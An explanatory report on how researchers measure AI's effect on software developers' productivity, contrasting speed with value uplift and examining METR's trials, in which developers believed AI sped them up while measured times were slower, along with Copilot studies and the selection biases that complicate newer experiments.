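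The estimate changes little with the assumed elasticity, but it does depend on how much the new code is worth. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33x and 2.66x. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that even this relied too heavily on one metric. Rush estimated that the real increase in code would be closer to 2.5x if AI code is 1.5 times as long for the same function and about half of what remains after correcting for length has very little value. Under Kwa's basic formula, that increase would mean an uplift of about 1.6x. Kwa still thought an uplift of more than 2x was likely and 2.5x was a reasonable central estimate, but accepted that researchers may write some code mainly because it has become fun.

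### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks overstates value most when nobody would have bothered with the tasks before AI made them quick. Cunningham compares this to selling a Cadillac, a luxury car, for the price of a Toyota while the prices of other cars stay the same. Someone who would have bought the Toyota now drives a Cadillac, but isn't better off by the full difference between the two cars' old prices. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task of modest value that a person does only because AI has made it quick.

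In notes to its survey of technical workers, METR (2026) describes an academic who uses AI to make a small website. The website takes four hours, a tenth of the working week, and would have taken 30 times as long without AI. The speed uplift for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, 120 of them on the website.

The academic would never have spent three weeks on that website. Suppose it would have been worth making only if it took at most ten hours. It is then worth about as much as ten hours of ordinary work, which makes the whole week worth 36 + 10, or 46 hours. The value uplift is therefore 46 ÷ 40, or 1.15x. The uplift on old tasks is exactly 1x, since AI didn't speed up anything the academic used to do. To estimate the value of a Cadillac task, it helps to ask how long someone would have been willing to spend on it without AI,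 rather than how long it would have taken.

There is no limit to how far apart the two figures, 1.15x and 3.9x here, can be. If the website would have taken 300 times as long without AI, the speed uplift would be 30.9x, but the website's value would be the same. Cunningham and Whitfill illustrate this with a demand curve, which plots how much of a task a person does against the time it takes. The gain in value is the area under the curve between the old time and the new one. Uplift on new tasks in effect assumes that the person would have wanted the full amount even at the old time.

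Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, gives a real example. Whitfill built almost no personal apps until Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Cursor and Claude Opus 4 had already made such apps easier to build, but Whitfill still hadn't found them worth the effort. Work that would once have taken months now takes minutes, but Whitfill's earlier lack of interest is good evidence that the apps were not worth much.

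Kwa gives further examples from METR's staff, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa also points out that such work must have some value. If AI makes a task 25 times as fast and a sensible person still chooses to spend an hour on it, the result must be worth at least an hour of their usual work. The task would have taken 25 hours by hand, so each of those hours is worth at least a twenty-fifth of a normal hour.

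It is unclear how common Cadillac tasks are. In METR's study of its staff's coding sessions, one person looked back at eight pull requests and judged that they would not have done three and a half of them without AI. The person estimated that these made up about 47% of the time all eight would have taken by hand. This is a very small sample, but if the proportion were typical, nearly half of a measured speedup could come from work that people used to consider not worth doing. METR expected such work to create a gap between how much faster people said they were and how much more value they said they produced, but the gap in its survey was smaller than expected.

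Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that Cadillac tasks partly explain why workers feel 2x to 10x as productive while growth in the wider economy remains modest. Windfall Trust finds this potentially more convincing than explanations based on measurement error or the slow spread of AI. Even large gains in value among developers would also have little effect on national figures, because most people don't write software for work.

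### Valuable work that was out of reach

Some of the work that people do only because they have AI is very valuable. Without AI, they might have lacked the skill or the time to do it. METR lists this as one way that a measure of speed can miss part of the gain.

Uplift on old tasks leaves out such work. If the work was impossible without AI, uplift on new tasks is infinite, because no amount of time would have been enough. The value uplift could then be anywhere above the uplift on old tasks, so one would have to measure value directly, for example as revenue.

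For such work, uplift in value can even exceed uplift on new tasks. Suppose a client will award a contract to a developer who delivers a working prototype within a week. The prototype would take three weeks without AI and one week with it, and the contract is worth ten weeks of ordinary work. Without AI, the developer would have spent the week on ordinary work. Uplift in value is therefore 10x, although uplift on new tasks is 3x.

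This breaks the rule that value lies between the two speeds, even though the developer judged everything correctly. The proof of the upper limit assumed that a person without AI could do a fraction of the new work and get the same fraction of its value, but a third of a prototype wouldn't win a contract. In software, a half-finished migration or an unreleased product is often worth nothing, so doubling the work can more than double the value.

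### Ord's objection and the limits of the ordering

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, criticized the METR economists' assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that translate amounts of work into value. According to Windfall Trust, the economists acknowledged that these assumptions were simplifications but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader ones.

*Formal Uplift* contains one such extension, which counts value in hours of free time and drops the assumption that doubling all work doubles its value. The gain in value is still at least the number of hours that AI would save on the old tasks, and at most the number it saves on the new ones. For the academic's website, this gives a wide range, from 0 to 116 hours. This version assumes that people have enough time to trade free hours for any work worth doing, so it doesn't cover the prototype, where the deadline made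 that impossible.

Another definition of value uplift is how much longer a person would need without AI to produce work of equal value. For the prototype, the answer is three weeks instead of one, or 3x, assuming the client would wait. On this definition the upper limit always holds if people choose sensibly, because repeating the new tasks without AI is one way to produce the same value, and there may be quicker ones. This works because the definition ignores the deadline, although most of AI's benefit for the prototype came from meeting it. Ord's objection therefore matters most for all-or-nothing projects under time pressure. The simpler assumptions are much more plausible for a developer with a long list of small, independent tasks.

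METR also gives practical reasons why the ordering could reverse. People divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and they may be wrong. Suppose the developer in the running example wrongly believes that AI greatly helps with the other work, and so spends seven hours on it and one on coding. The developer produces four units of code and seven of other work, which would have taken 11 hours without AI. Uplift on new tasks is then 11 ÷ 8, or 1.38x, below the 1.6x for old tasks. Value rises to only 1.32x its level without AI, less than either measure of speed.

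A person may also use AI where it doesn't yet help, giving up some output today to learn how it works and be faster later. Employees don't always have good reasons to maximize the value of their work. And the boundaries of a task are partly arbitrary. If a developer used to write three tests for each feature and now has an agent write fifty, one could call this the same task done more thoroughly or 47 new tasks, and the uplift on old tasks would depend on which description one chooses.

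Researchers can prevent shifts between tasks by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of working time to make a program for training AI models run faster, and randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x. Switching to easier or less valuable work cannot have inflated this figure, because everyone had the same task. But the figure compares two AI models, not AI with no AI, and it applies to a single task that the researchers chose.

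## How developers misjudged their own speed

A developer working out a multiplier usually has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. METR compared such guesses with recorded working times in a trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers believed that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but the recorded times were 19% longer when they could use AI.

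### The trial

To find developers who regularly work on large open-source projects, Becker and colleagues recruited through professional networks, on Reddit and among active contributors on GitHub. Fifty-one developers filled in the first form, about 20 had the experience and time to take part, and 16 remain in the results. METR excluded one developer for widespread cheating and two whose projects had paused. On average, the 16 had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid developers $150 an hour. It decided against a bonus for each finished task because that might have led them to split tasks up or lower their standards.

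Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add that they already wanted to work on, breaking large items into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because developers defined each task before the toss, access to AI could not affect which tasks they chose, so Cadillac tasks could not inflate the result.

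Random assignment put 136 tasks in the group that allowed AI and 110 in the group that didn't. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR gave the developers Cursor subscriptions and a short training session.

The developers logged their working time on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for but not the days spent waiting for the review. They also recorded their screens, which let METR check the logs. On the tasks where METR could compare the two, the slowdown was 24% by the logged times and 25% by the length of the recordings.

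METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI. The constants α, β and δ are estimated from the data, and ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain. Because the equation uses logarithms, AI multiplies the time by e^β whether a task is short or long. METR estimated e^β at 1.19, a 19% slowdown. Including the forecast corrects for differences in difficulty. By chance, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and developers forecast that they would take an average of 116 minutes without AI, compared with 106 for the other tasks. Comparing average times without this correction would have given a slowdown of 34%.

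Becker and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, or a multiplier between 0.98x and 0.72x. The slowdown persisted when they tried other estimators, made extreme assumptions about missing review times, or left out developers who hadn't finished all their tasks. One alternative method, which accounts for chance in the selection of developers, gave a somewhat wider interval. Because a slightly wider interval could include zero, the evidence that AI slowed these developers is reasonable but not overwhelming, while the evidence against a 20% saving is much stronger.

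METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result. It described the design to them in detail and offered money for accuracy, but they were even further off than the developers:

| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64x |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32x |
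| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25x |
| Measured | +19% | 0.84x |

Because AI was optional, it should never have slowed down developers who wanted to be fast and judged its effect correctly. METR therefore lists overoptimism about AI among the likely causes of the slowdown. It also lists the AI's low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and writing the code by hand.

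The 19% slowdown reflects the tools of early 2025, not those of late 2026. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025, and the developers used an assistant in their editor rather than a team of agents working unattended for hours. In METR's second experiment, begun in August 2025, returning developers appeared to be faster with AI, although METR considers that estimate unreliable. The first trial remains useful mainly as evidence of how well people judge their own speed.

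### Objections and METR's replies

METR's sample of sixteen developers is small. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call the result notable but hard to generalise because of the sample size and the variety of tasks. The small sample mainly makes it harder to tell whether the result applies to other developers. METR claims little about that and states that its participants may not represent most software development. Whether AI slowed down the participants themselves depends more on the number of tasks, which was 246, and METR estimates that it slowed three quarters of them.

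Critics also objected that the developers knew their code too well to need help. METR agrees that this probably contributed to the slowdown, which was larger on tasks that developers rated as familiar and on those for which they needed little documentation. Participants said that AI lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay. They found it more useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, using a feature of the version-control system Git for the first time, guessed that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. METR considers its result compatible with large speedups on new projects or in unfamiliar code.

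The objection that developers lacked practice is harder to settle, since only 44% had used Cursor before. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *Cursor makes developers less effective?* notes that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was 38% faster with AI. It also quotes Simon Willison, who suspected that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is.

Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor, and no meaningful difference between developers who had used it before and those who hadn't. Beyond 50 hours, they found a speedup of about 25%, but it came from a single developer. After they published the paper online, a second participant, correcting an earlier answer, told them of having used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks reduces the estimated speedup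 beyond 50 hours to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show whether long practice helps.

Another possibility is that developers used the extra time to do more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour they had forecast for the work, though the difference could be due to chance. But the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts. METR's case against a bias in who took part is weaker. Developers who rely heavily on AI, and who might have gained more from it, may have stayed away because they would have had to give it up on half their tasks.

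### Where the error came from

The developers were good at predicting how long tasks would take without AI, and nearly all of their error was in predicting how long tasks would take with it. Becker and colleagues report that tasks took 2.0 hours on average and that those with AI took 34% longer than the others, before any correction for difficulty. Tasks without AI therefore took about 100 minutes, close to the average forecast of 106, while tasks with AI took about 135 minutes, against a forecast of 87.

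The developers still believed in a speedup after the trial, even though METR calculated the slowdown from times they had logged themselves. Their logs couldn't show how long an AI task would have taken without AI, because nobody did the same task both ways. Each developer averaged about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours. With so few tasks and so much variation, a 19% difference would be almost impossible to notice.

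When a task done with AI takes longer than expected, the developer can also conclude that it was harder than it looked. One participant, who maintains a web-browser engine written in JavaScript, forecast 30 minutes for a performance problem and an hour for a batch of tests. With AI, each took more than four hours. The developer wondered whether the tasks would have taken even longer without AI. Some of the developer's forecasts for tasks without AI were also far off, both too high and too low, so AI was not obviously the cause of the overruns.

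The lack of a comparison explains why the developers could be wrong, but not why they were too optimistic. One popular explanation is that waiting for an AI and reviewing its code feel easier than typing, so people underestimate how long they take. METR measured how long these activities took, but not how long they felt. Its staff labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds, and kept 84 hours after removing unreliable recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing. They were also idle somewhat more. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took about 4%.

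Those shares are too small to explain the whole error. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. If the developer forgot all the waiting and reviewing, 13% of the total, the task would still seem to have taken about 104 minutes, whereas the developers' belief implied 80. They would also have had to forget much of the time they spent prompting, idling or doing ordinary work.

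People can apparently find it hard to check an agent's work and still feel that they have less to do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of people who work with coding agents, 59% said that understanding and reviewing code they had not written was very or extremely demanding, but 83% said that agents reduced their workload. Half of all respondents both reported a lighter workload and rated at least five kinds of supervision as very or extremely demanding.

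Another possible explanation is that people mistake less effort for less time. Some of METR's participants said working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, which suggests they valued something about it other than speed. The maintainer of the browser engine found repetitive work more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. In retrospect, the maintainer thought AI had made the work feel faster while slowing it down.

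Another test also showed that a tool can make work easier without making it faster. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), developers of industrial robots tried an agent on two separate days. They completed no more tasks with it and were no faster, but they appreciated having less monotonous typing to do. The idea that people mistake ease for speed is still conjecture, because neither study tested it directly.

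The idea that selective memory misled developers is also conjecture. Vella and Blincoe warn that engineers looking back over months of AI use may give too much weight to memorable events. Avoiding three hours of work on an unfamiliar feature is easier to remember than losing five minutes here and there to corrections. But failures can be memorable too, such as the hour that one METR participant wasted, so selective memory wouldn't necessarily make AI seem more helpful than it was.

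In the podcast episode *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, Patrick McKenzie brought up "flow", the state of deep concentration in which programmers lose track of time. Flow could distort a programmer's memory of a working day, but it is a weaker explanation for METR's result, because the developers' logs closely matched the screen recordings. They knew roughly how long they had worked on each task.

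All these explanations concern the experience of working with AI, but the developers had made nearly the same error before the trial began. The outside experts, who did none of the tasks, made a larger error. A simpler explanation is that everyone expected a speedup and that 15 varied tasks gave the developers little reason to change their minds. This is also conjecture, but it explains both the forecasts and the later beliefs.

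The developers could tell which tasks suited AI better, even though they overestimated how much it would help overall. On the one-third of tasks where they expected AI to help most, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. A developer's opinion about where AI is useful may therefore deserve more trust than their estimate of how much it speeds them up.

### Perceived gains in other studies

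Few studies have measured the same people's real and perceived speed, so most other evidence of a gap is indirect. The broadest comparison comes from the review by Wittig and colleagues. It covers 45 papers and reports, 27 of which study productivity explicitly, and the reviewers classified 167 results from those 27 by direction:

| Type of result | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Number |
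|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| Objective | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 77 |

Perceived results are positive more often than objective ones and negative less than half as often. However, most objective results are positive too, so the review doesn't suggest that developers generally imagine their gains. The review counts the direction of each result, not its size, and the two rows often come from different studies of different outcomes. Because some papers contributed several results, the reviewers treat their statistical tests as exploratory.

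Part of the difference may come from how researchers word their questions. Wittig and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they agree that an AI tool has improved their productivity. Someone who disagrees may have noticed no change or become slower, and the answer doesn't show which. A survey made up of such questions will find few losses even if respondents judge their own speed perfectly.

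A survey at the bank BNY Mellon used a scale with the same limitation. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 2,898 of the bank's engineers about GitHub Copilot. The survey asked how much time the tool saved per week, with options from "No time savings" to "2+ hours per week", so nobody could report losing time. Even on this scale, about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Saving one hour in a 40-hour week is a 2.5% reduction, or a multiplier of 1.03x. Yet 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot.

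Engineers' satisfaction with a tool was a poor guide even to how much time they thought it saved. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied although they reported saving only about 30 minutes a week, and more than 100 who reported saving at least two hours were neutral or dissatisfied. Because both measures are self-reported, they can't show whether the engineers misjudged their time.

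A company survey described in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) lets people report a loss by asking whether a tool saved or lost them time in the past week, and how many hours. Losses count as negative numbers, though people can still misjudge how large they were. The survey also asks how much time people lost dealing with colleagues' work that they suspected was AI-generated. A developer's own estimate would normally leave this time out, because somebody else loses it.

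Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Both times, 84% said that AI had improved their productivity. Among people who answered both surveys, the share who said it had worsened their concentration, mental effort or feedback while working rose from 14% to 27%. Changes in these ratings were not significantly related to changes in perceived productivity. The surveys excluded anyone who had stopped using AI, so the 84% covers only current users.

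Vella and Blincoe also suggest that developers may not recognise all the checking they do as work on AI output. Respondents reported spending only slightly more time reviewing code than before, and less time testing it. They may not think of deciding whether to accept a suggestion, or scanning it for errors, as "review" or "testing", so they may leave it out when they estimate how much time AI takes them. The surveys didn't measure working time, so they can't confirm this.

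One participant wrote that "boring mechanical tasks", such as updating tests and adding translations, were "10x less effort" with AI. The developer was describing effort rather than time, and only some of the work, so this is not a claim of 10x productivity.

### Correcting a claim of 3x

Some readers of METR's trial discount every self-reported gain by the same amount, but they could calculate that amount in more than one way. The developers believed tasks took 80% as long with AI, when they actually took 119% as long. The error was 39 percentage points, or a factor of about 1.49 (119 ÷ 80).

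Suppose a developer claims 3x, which means that tasks take 33% as long as before. Adding 39 points makes that 72%, or a multiplier of 1.4x. Multiplying by 1.49 instead gives 50%, or 2x. The two methods agree for the 1.25x that METR's developers reported and diverge for larger claims:

| Claimed multiplier | After adding 39 points to the time | After multiplying the time by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 0.84x | 0.84x |
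| 2x | 1.12x | 1.34x |
| 3x | 1.38x | 2.02x |
| 10x | 2.04x | 6.72x |

If the correction adds points, no claim can come out above 2.6x, because the corrected time would be 39% of the original even if AI did the work instantly. Using a factor avoids this ceiling and seems more natural for ratios, but METR's average isn't enough to tell which method is right. To find out, researchers would need to compare beliefs with measurements at several speeds, including high ones.

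The size of the error is also uncertain. If the true slowdown was between 2% and 39%, developers underestimated their time by a factor of 1.28 to 1.74. Dividing a claimed 3x speedup by that factor gives 1.7x to 2.4x. Adding the error in percentage points to the claimed time instead gives 1.1x to 1.8x.

The Copilot experiment by Peng and colleagues would suggest a correction in the opposite direction. If participants' estimate of a 35% gain referred to output, they put the multiplier at 1.35x when it was 2.26x. Correcting for that error would turn a claim of 3x into 5x. This correction is no better as a general rule, because some participants had not used Copilot in the experiment and were only imagining its effect. But the experiment does show that self-reports can be too low as well as too high.

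Joel Becker made a similar point to McKenzie. Because the trial was small, he was reluctant to say that developers are always too optimistic and preferred to call their reports "unreliable". On that view, readers should treat a claim of 3x as more uncertain, but not automatically lower it to 2x or 1.4x. The developers in METR's trial also judged a fixed list of tasks, whereas someone who says 3x today may be counting Cadillac tasks.

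A developer who claims 3x could test it with far fewer tasks than METR needed, because a large effect is easier to detect. They could list 20 tasks, randomly choose ten to do without AI, and log the hours each task takes. If their tasks vary about as much as those in METR's trial, a true 3x speedup would typically produce a confidence interval of roughly 1.7x to 5x, which is wide but clearly above 1x, or no gain. The main drawback is that the ten tasks done without AI would take three times as long if the claim is true.

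## Why experiments without AI have become hard to run

To measure what AI does for developers, researchers need some developers to work without it. That was easy in 2022, when few people had an AI coding tool. By late 2025, many developers refused to give theirs up, even for pay, and some of those who agreed withheld the tasks where they expected AI to help most. The latest experiments therefore probably understate the gain from AI, but it is hard to tell by how much.

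### Two experiments with early Copilot

In May and June 2022, Peng and colleagues recruited 95 programmers through Upwork, a site for freelancers, to write the same simple web server in JavaScript. They randomly assigned 45 of them to receive GitHub Copilot and a one-minute video about it, while the other 50 could use anything else, including web search. The researchers timed each participant from opening the assignment until their code first passed all twelve tests. Faster participants earned more, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

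The result, 55.8% less time or a 2.26x speedup, compares only the 35 people in each group who finished, leaving out 10 with Copilot and 15 without it. If those left out were mostly slow programmers, the comparison makes the group without Copilot look faster than it was and understates the tool's benefit. On the other hand, the task suited autocomplete because it was short and clearly specified and required almost no knowledge of existing code.

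Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials of Copilot that three companies ran with their own developers. Microsoft started with 1,746 developers in September 2022, the consulting firm Accenture with 320 in July 2023, and an unnamed electronics manufacturer with 3,054 that autumn. Microsoft and Accenture randomly chose which people or teams got Copilot. The manufacturer gave it to everyone within weeks, in random order. The researchers counted the pull requests that developers completed each week while doing their usual work.

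Many developers who were offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders the following February raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the gain for those who took up the tool. In its simplest form, the method divides the difference in output between the groups by the difference in take-up. If 40% of one group and nobody in the other used Copilot, and the first group produced 10% more, the gain per user would be 10% ÷ 0.4, or 25%.

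The estimated gains were 27% at Microsoft (with a standard error of 13 percentage points), 18% at Accenture (19 points) and 54% at the manufacturer (43 points). Only Microsoft's result is clearly distinguishable from zero. The headline figure of 26% is an average that gives more weight to more precise estimates, and Microsoft's result has about 64% of the weight. Cui and colleagues describe another trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. The estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that trial would lower the average gain to 21%.

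### Why the results can differ

The freelancers became 2.26 times as fast at one exercise, the company developers completed 1.26 times as many tasks a week, and the developers in METR's first trial worked 0.84 times as fast. Chance could explain some of the difference between the two Copilot results, because their confidence intervals overlap between 1.27x and 1.46x. Chance is a poor explanation for METR's result, because its interval lies entirely below 1x.

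A better explanation is that the researchers measured different work. By Amdahl's law, a 2.26x speedup on 37% of the week would make the whole week's work 1.26 times as fast. Nobody measured that 37%, but the calculation shows that the two Copilot results can both be right.

The developers and their code differed too. The freelancers wrote a new program, while METR's participants changed large projects they had known for years. Peng and colleagues found larger gains among less experienced developers, as did Cui and colleagues, and METR had recruited very experienced ones. Michels and colleagues conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code, but that the gain shrinks or reverses in mature projects. This would explain most of the disagreement, but they found no study designed to test it. Such a study would have to give the same developers comparable tasks in new and mature code, with the same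 tools.

### METR's second experiment

METR began another experiment in August 2025 to find out whether newer tools had changed its result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trust the data enough to estimate the current effect of AI. The experiment covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. As before, METR randomly chose which of their own tasks the developers could do with AI.

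| Group | Change in time with AI | Multiplier | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returning developers | −18% | 1.22x | 0.92x to 1.61x |
| New recruits | −4% | 1.04x | 0.92x to 1.18x |

Both intervals include 1x, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The 0.84x is an average over all sixteen original participants. Only ten of them came back, and those ten brought different tasks, so the difference between 0.84x and the returning developers' 1.22x doesn't show how much they sped up as the tools improved.

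METR believes that AI did speed these developers up, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. It went further in its *Progress Report* (2026), writing that its new data suggest "material acceleration" from recent models. The estimates alone are too imprecise to support this claim, but METR also relies on conversations with participants and an argument about which developers and tasks are missing from the data.

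### Who and what went missing

A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half of their work without AI, even if METR paid them and let them choose the tasks. Developers who decline to take part for this reason probably expect the most from AI. If their expectations are right, the experiment includes too many developers whom AI helps only a little, and its estimate of AI's benefit is too low. Their expectations could be wrong, as the forecasts in METR's first trial were, so the size of this bias is uncertain.

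METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Suppose a developer values an hour at $100, and a task takes ten hours longer without AI. Those extra hours leave the developer $500 better off at the old rate but $500 worse off at the new one. Lower pay therefore drives away people who would lose a lot of time without AI, which again makes the estimate too low. It may also have put off senior developers, whose time is expensive. Since earlier studies found smaller gains among experienced people, losing them could push the estimate up. METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

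Participants still chose which tasks to submit. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks were affected. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore likely missed the tasks on which someone might base a 10x claim. In METR's first trial, developers could tell fairly well which tasks suited AI, so holding back these tasks very probably lowered the estimated speedup.

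Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose three tasks take 1, 2 and 9 hours without AI, and three similar tasks take 2 hours each with it. AI cuts the average time from 4 hours to 2. But if the developer abandons the nine-hour task, the average without AI drops to 1.5 hours, and AI appears to slow the developer down. Adjusting for developers' forecasts, as METR did in its first trial, helps only if the developer foresaw that the task would be long.

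Differences in quality could bias the estimated speedup in either direction. Some participants said that their code, tests or documentation differed depending on whether they could use AI. If they used AI to write extra tests, the estimate is too low because the time with AI includes more work. If they accepted worse code from AI, the estimate is too high.

Coding agents also made it harder to record time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Suppose a developer has agents work on two tasks at once and finishes both in two hours. If each task would have taken two hours by hand, the speedup is 2x. But if the developer logs two hours for each task, the total is four hours, which looks like no gain. A developer who logs only the time spent writing instructions, and forgets the time spent switching between tasks, overstates the gain.

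Some developers also said they took on different kinds of tasks when they had AI agents, so even accurate measurements of task time may not show how much more value they produced.

These problems have led some people to discard METR's first result as well. In *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, Thomas (2026), who leads a German software team, regrets having cited the 19% slowdown, arguing that participants had withheld tasks suited to AI. But the 30% to 50% figure comes from the second experiment. In the first, developers were paid three times as much as in the second, and fewer of them had come to rely on agents. Some of the same selection may have occurred in the first experiment, but METR has not withdrawn its result.

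### How 3.1x can turn into 1.14x

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight are ordinary, and AI cuts each from 2 hours to 1 hour 45 minutes. The other two are like the tasks that METR's participant avoided, and AI cuts each from 20 hours to 2 hours.

| Tasks | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 | 14 | 1.14x |
| Two tasks well suited to AI | 40 | 4 | 10x |
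| All ten | 56 | 18 | 3.11x |

If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the experiment will show 1.14x. Recruiting more such developers would make the estimate more precise, but neither that nor careful randomization would account for the missing tasks. If the developer withholds only one of the two large tasks, the multiplier for the rest is 36 ÷ 16, or 2.25x.

Even if the developer submitted all ten tasks, the experiment might not report 3.11x. The regression METR used in its first trial works with logarithms, so it gives a two-hour task about as much weight as a 20-hour one. For these tasks it would estimate about 1.76x, the geometric mean of the speedups. If the developer would never have spent 20 hours on either of the large tasks without AI, 3.11x also overstates the gain in value.

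The same arithmetic shows how far withheld tasks could be lowering METR's estimate. Suppose the new recruits' 4% saving is correct for the tasks they submitted, and AI makes the withheld tasks ten times as fast. If the withheld tasks would take up 20% of all hours worked without AI, the true multiplier is 1.27x. To reach 2x, they would have to take up about 53% of those hours. Even a few withheld tasks could do so if they are long. In the example, two of the ten tasks account for 71% of the hours. The calculation leaves out developers who refused to take part, and their gains could be larger still.

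### Differences within the data

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used METR's published data to look for tasks and developers with larger gains. Over the whole sample, AI saved an estimated 6% of developers' time, a speedup of 1.06x. The estimated saving was 12% (1.14x) on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The largest estimated saving for any developer was 25% (1.33x).

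The pattern supports METR's view that developers withheld tasks with above-average gains, but only weakly, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and deliberately favoured one that produced a large difference. The analysis also gives no confidence intervals, and with dozens of developers, some will appear to gain a lot by chance.

TFD then roughly estimated the effect of selection by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing half resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raised the estimated saving to about 20%, or 1.25x. TFD acknowledges that no such calculation can truly correct for missing data. The main weakness is that the missing tasks may be unlike any that developers submitted. If everyone withheld the tasks that AI made ten times as fast, researchers could not discover this from the remaining tasks.

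### What each repair gives up

METR has proposed several changes to the design, the simplest of which is to pay participants more. For 800 tasks that take two hours each, raising pay from $50 to $150 an hour would increase the total from $80,000 to $240,000. The tasks most worth recovering are also the most expensive, since a task that takes 20 hours without AI costs $3,000 at the higher rate. Higher pay would bring back some developers and tasks, but it wouldn't help with recording time when several agents run at once, or with differences in quality.

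METR also suggests shorter, more intensive trials, in which participants might follow the rules more closely. Someone who won't give up AI for months may give it up for a few days. But developers can easily postpone a task that long, so the tasks best suited to AI might still be missing from the trial. A short trial also can't show whether developers improve with practice, or whether they later lose time repairing AI-written code.

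#### Giving everyone the same task

If researchers choose the task, participants can't withhold it, and the researchers can check everyone's work against the same standard. Google did this in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), a trial in which 96 of its engineers worked on the same assigned task. Those with AI were about 21% faster after adjusting for other differences. According to Thomas, they took 96 minutes on average, compared with 114 for the others. Google's researchers warned that their confidence interval was large and that one laboratory task couldn't represent everyday work.

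The choice of task can determine an experiment's result. A researcher who picks a small new program will probably find a larger gain from AI than one who picks an obscure bug in an old program. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) notes that controlled comparisons of work with and without AI have covered few tasks and few outcomes. To estimate the gain for the whole job, researchers would need to test many tasks, chosen in proportion to how often developers do them. That selection soon goes out of date if AI changes what developers work on.

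Results can also depend on participants' experience with AI. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, developers completed 14 of 21 tasks without AI and 4 of 21 with an agent. On the second day, only the developer with the most AI experience completed a task with the agent, and that developer completed just one. A developer who rarely or never used AI completed none with the agent on either day. Researchers who recruit people willing to work without AI may end up with people who haven't learned to use it well.

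A set task also lets researchers test more than speed. In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), 52 developers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. PPC Land reports that those with AI finished only marginally faster and scored 50% on a test of what they had just used, compared with 67% for those without it.

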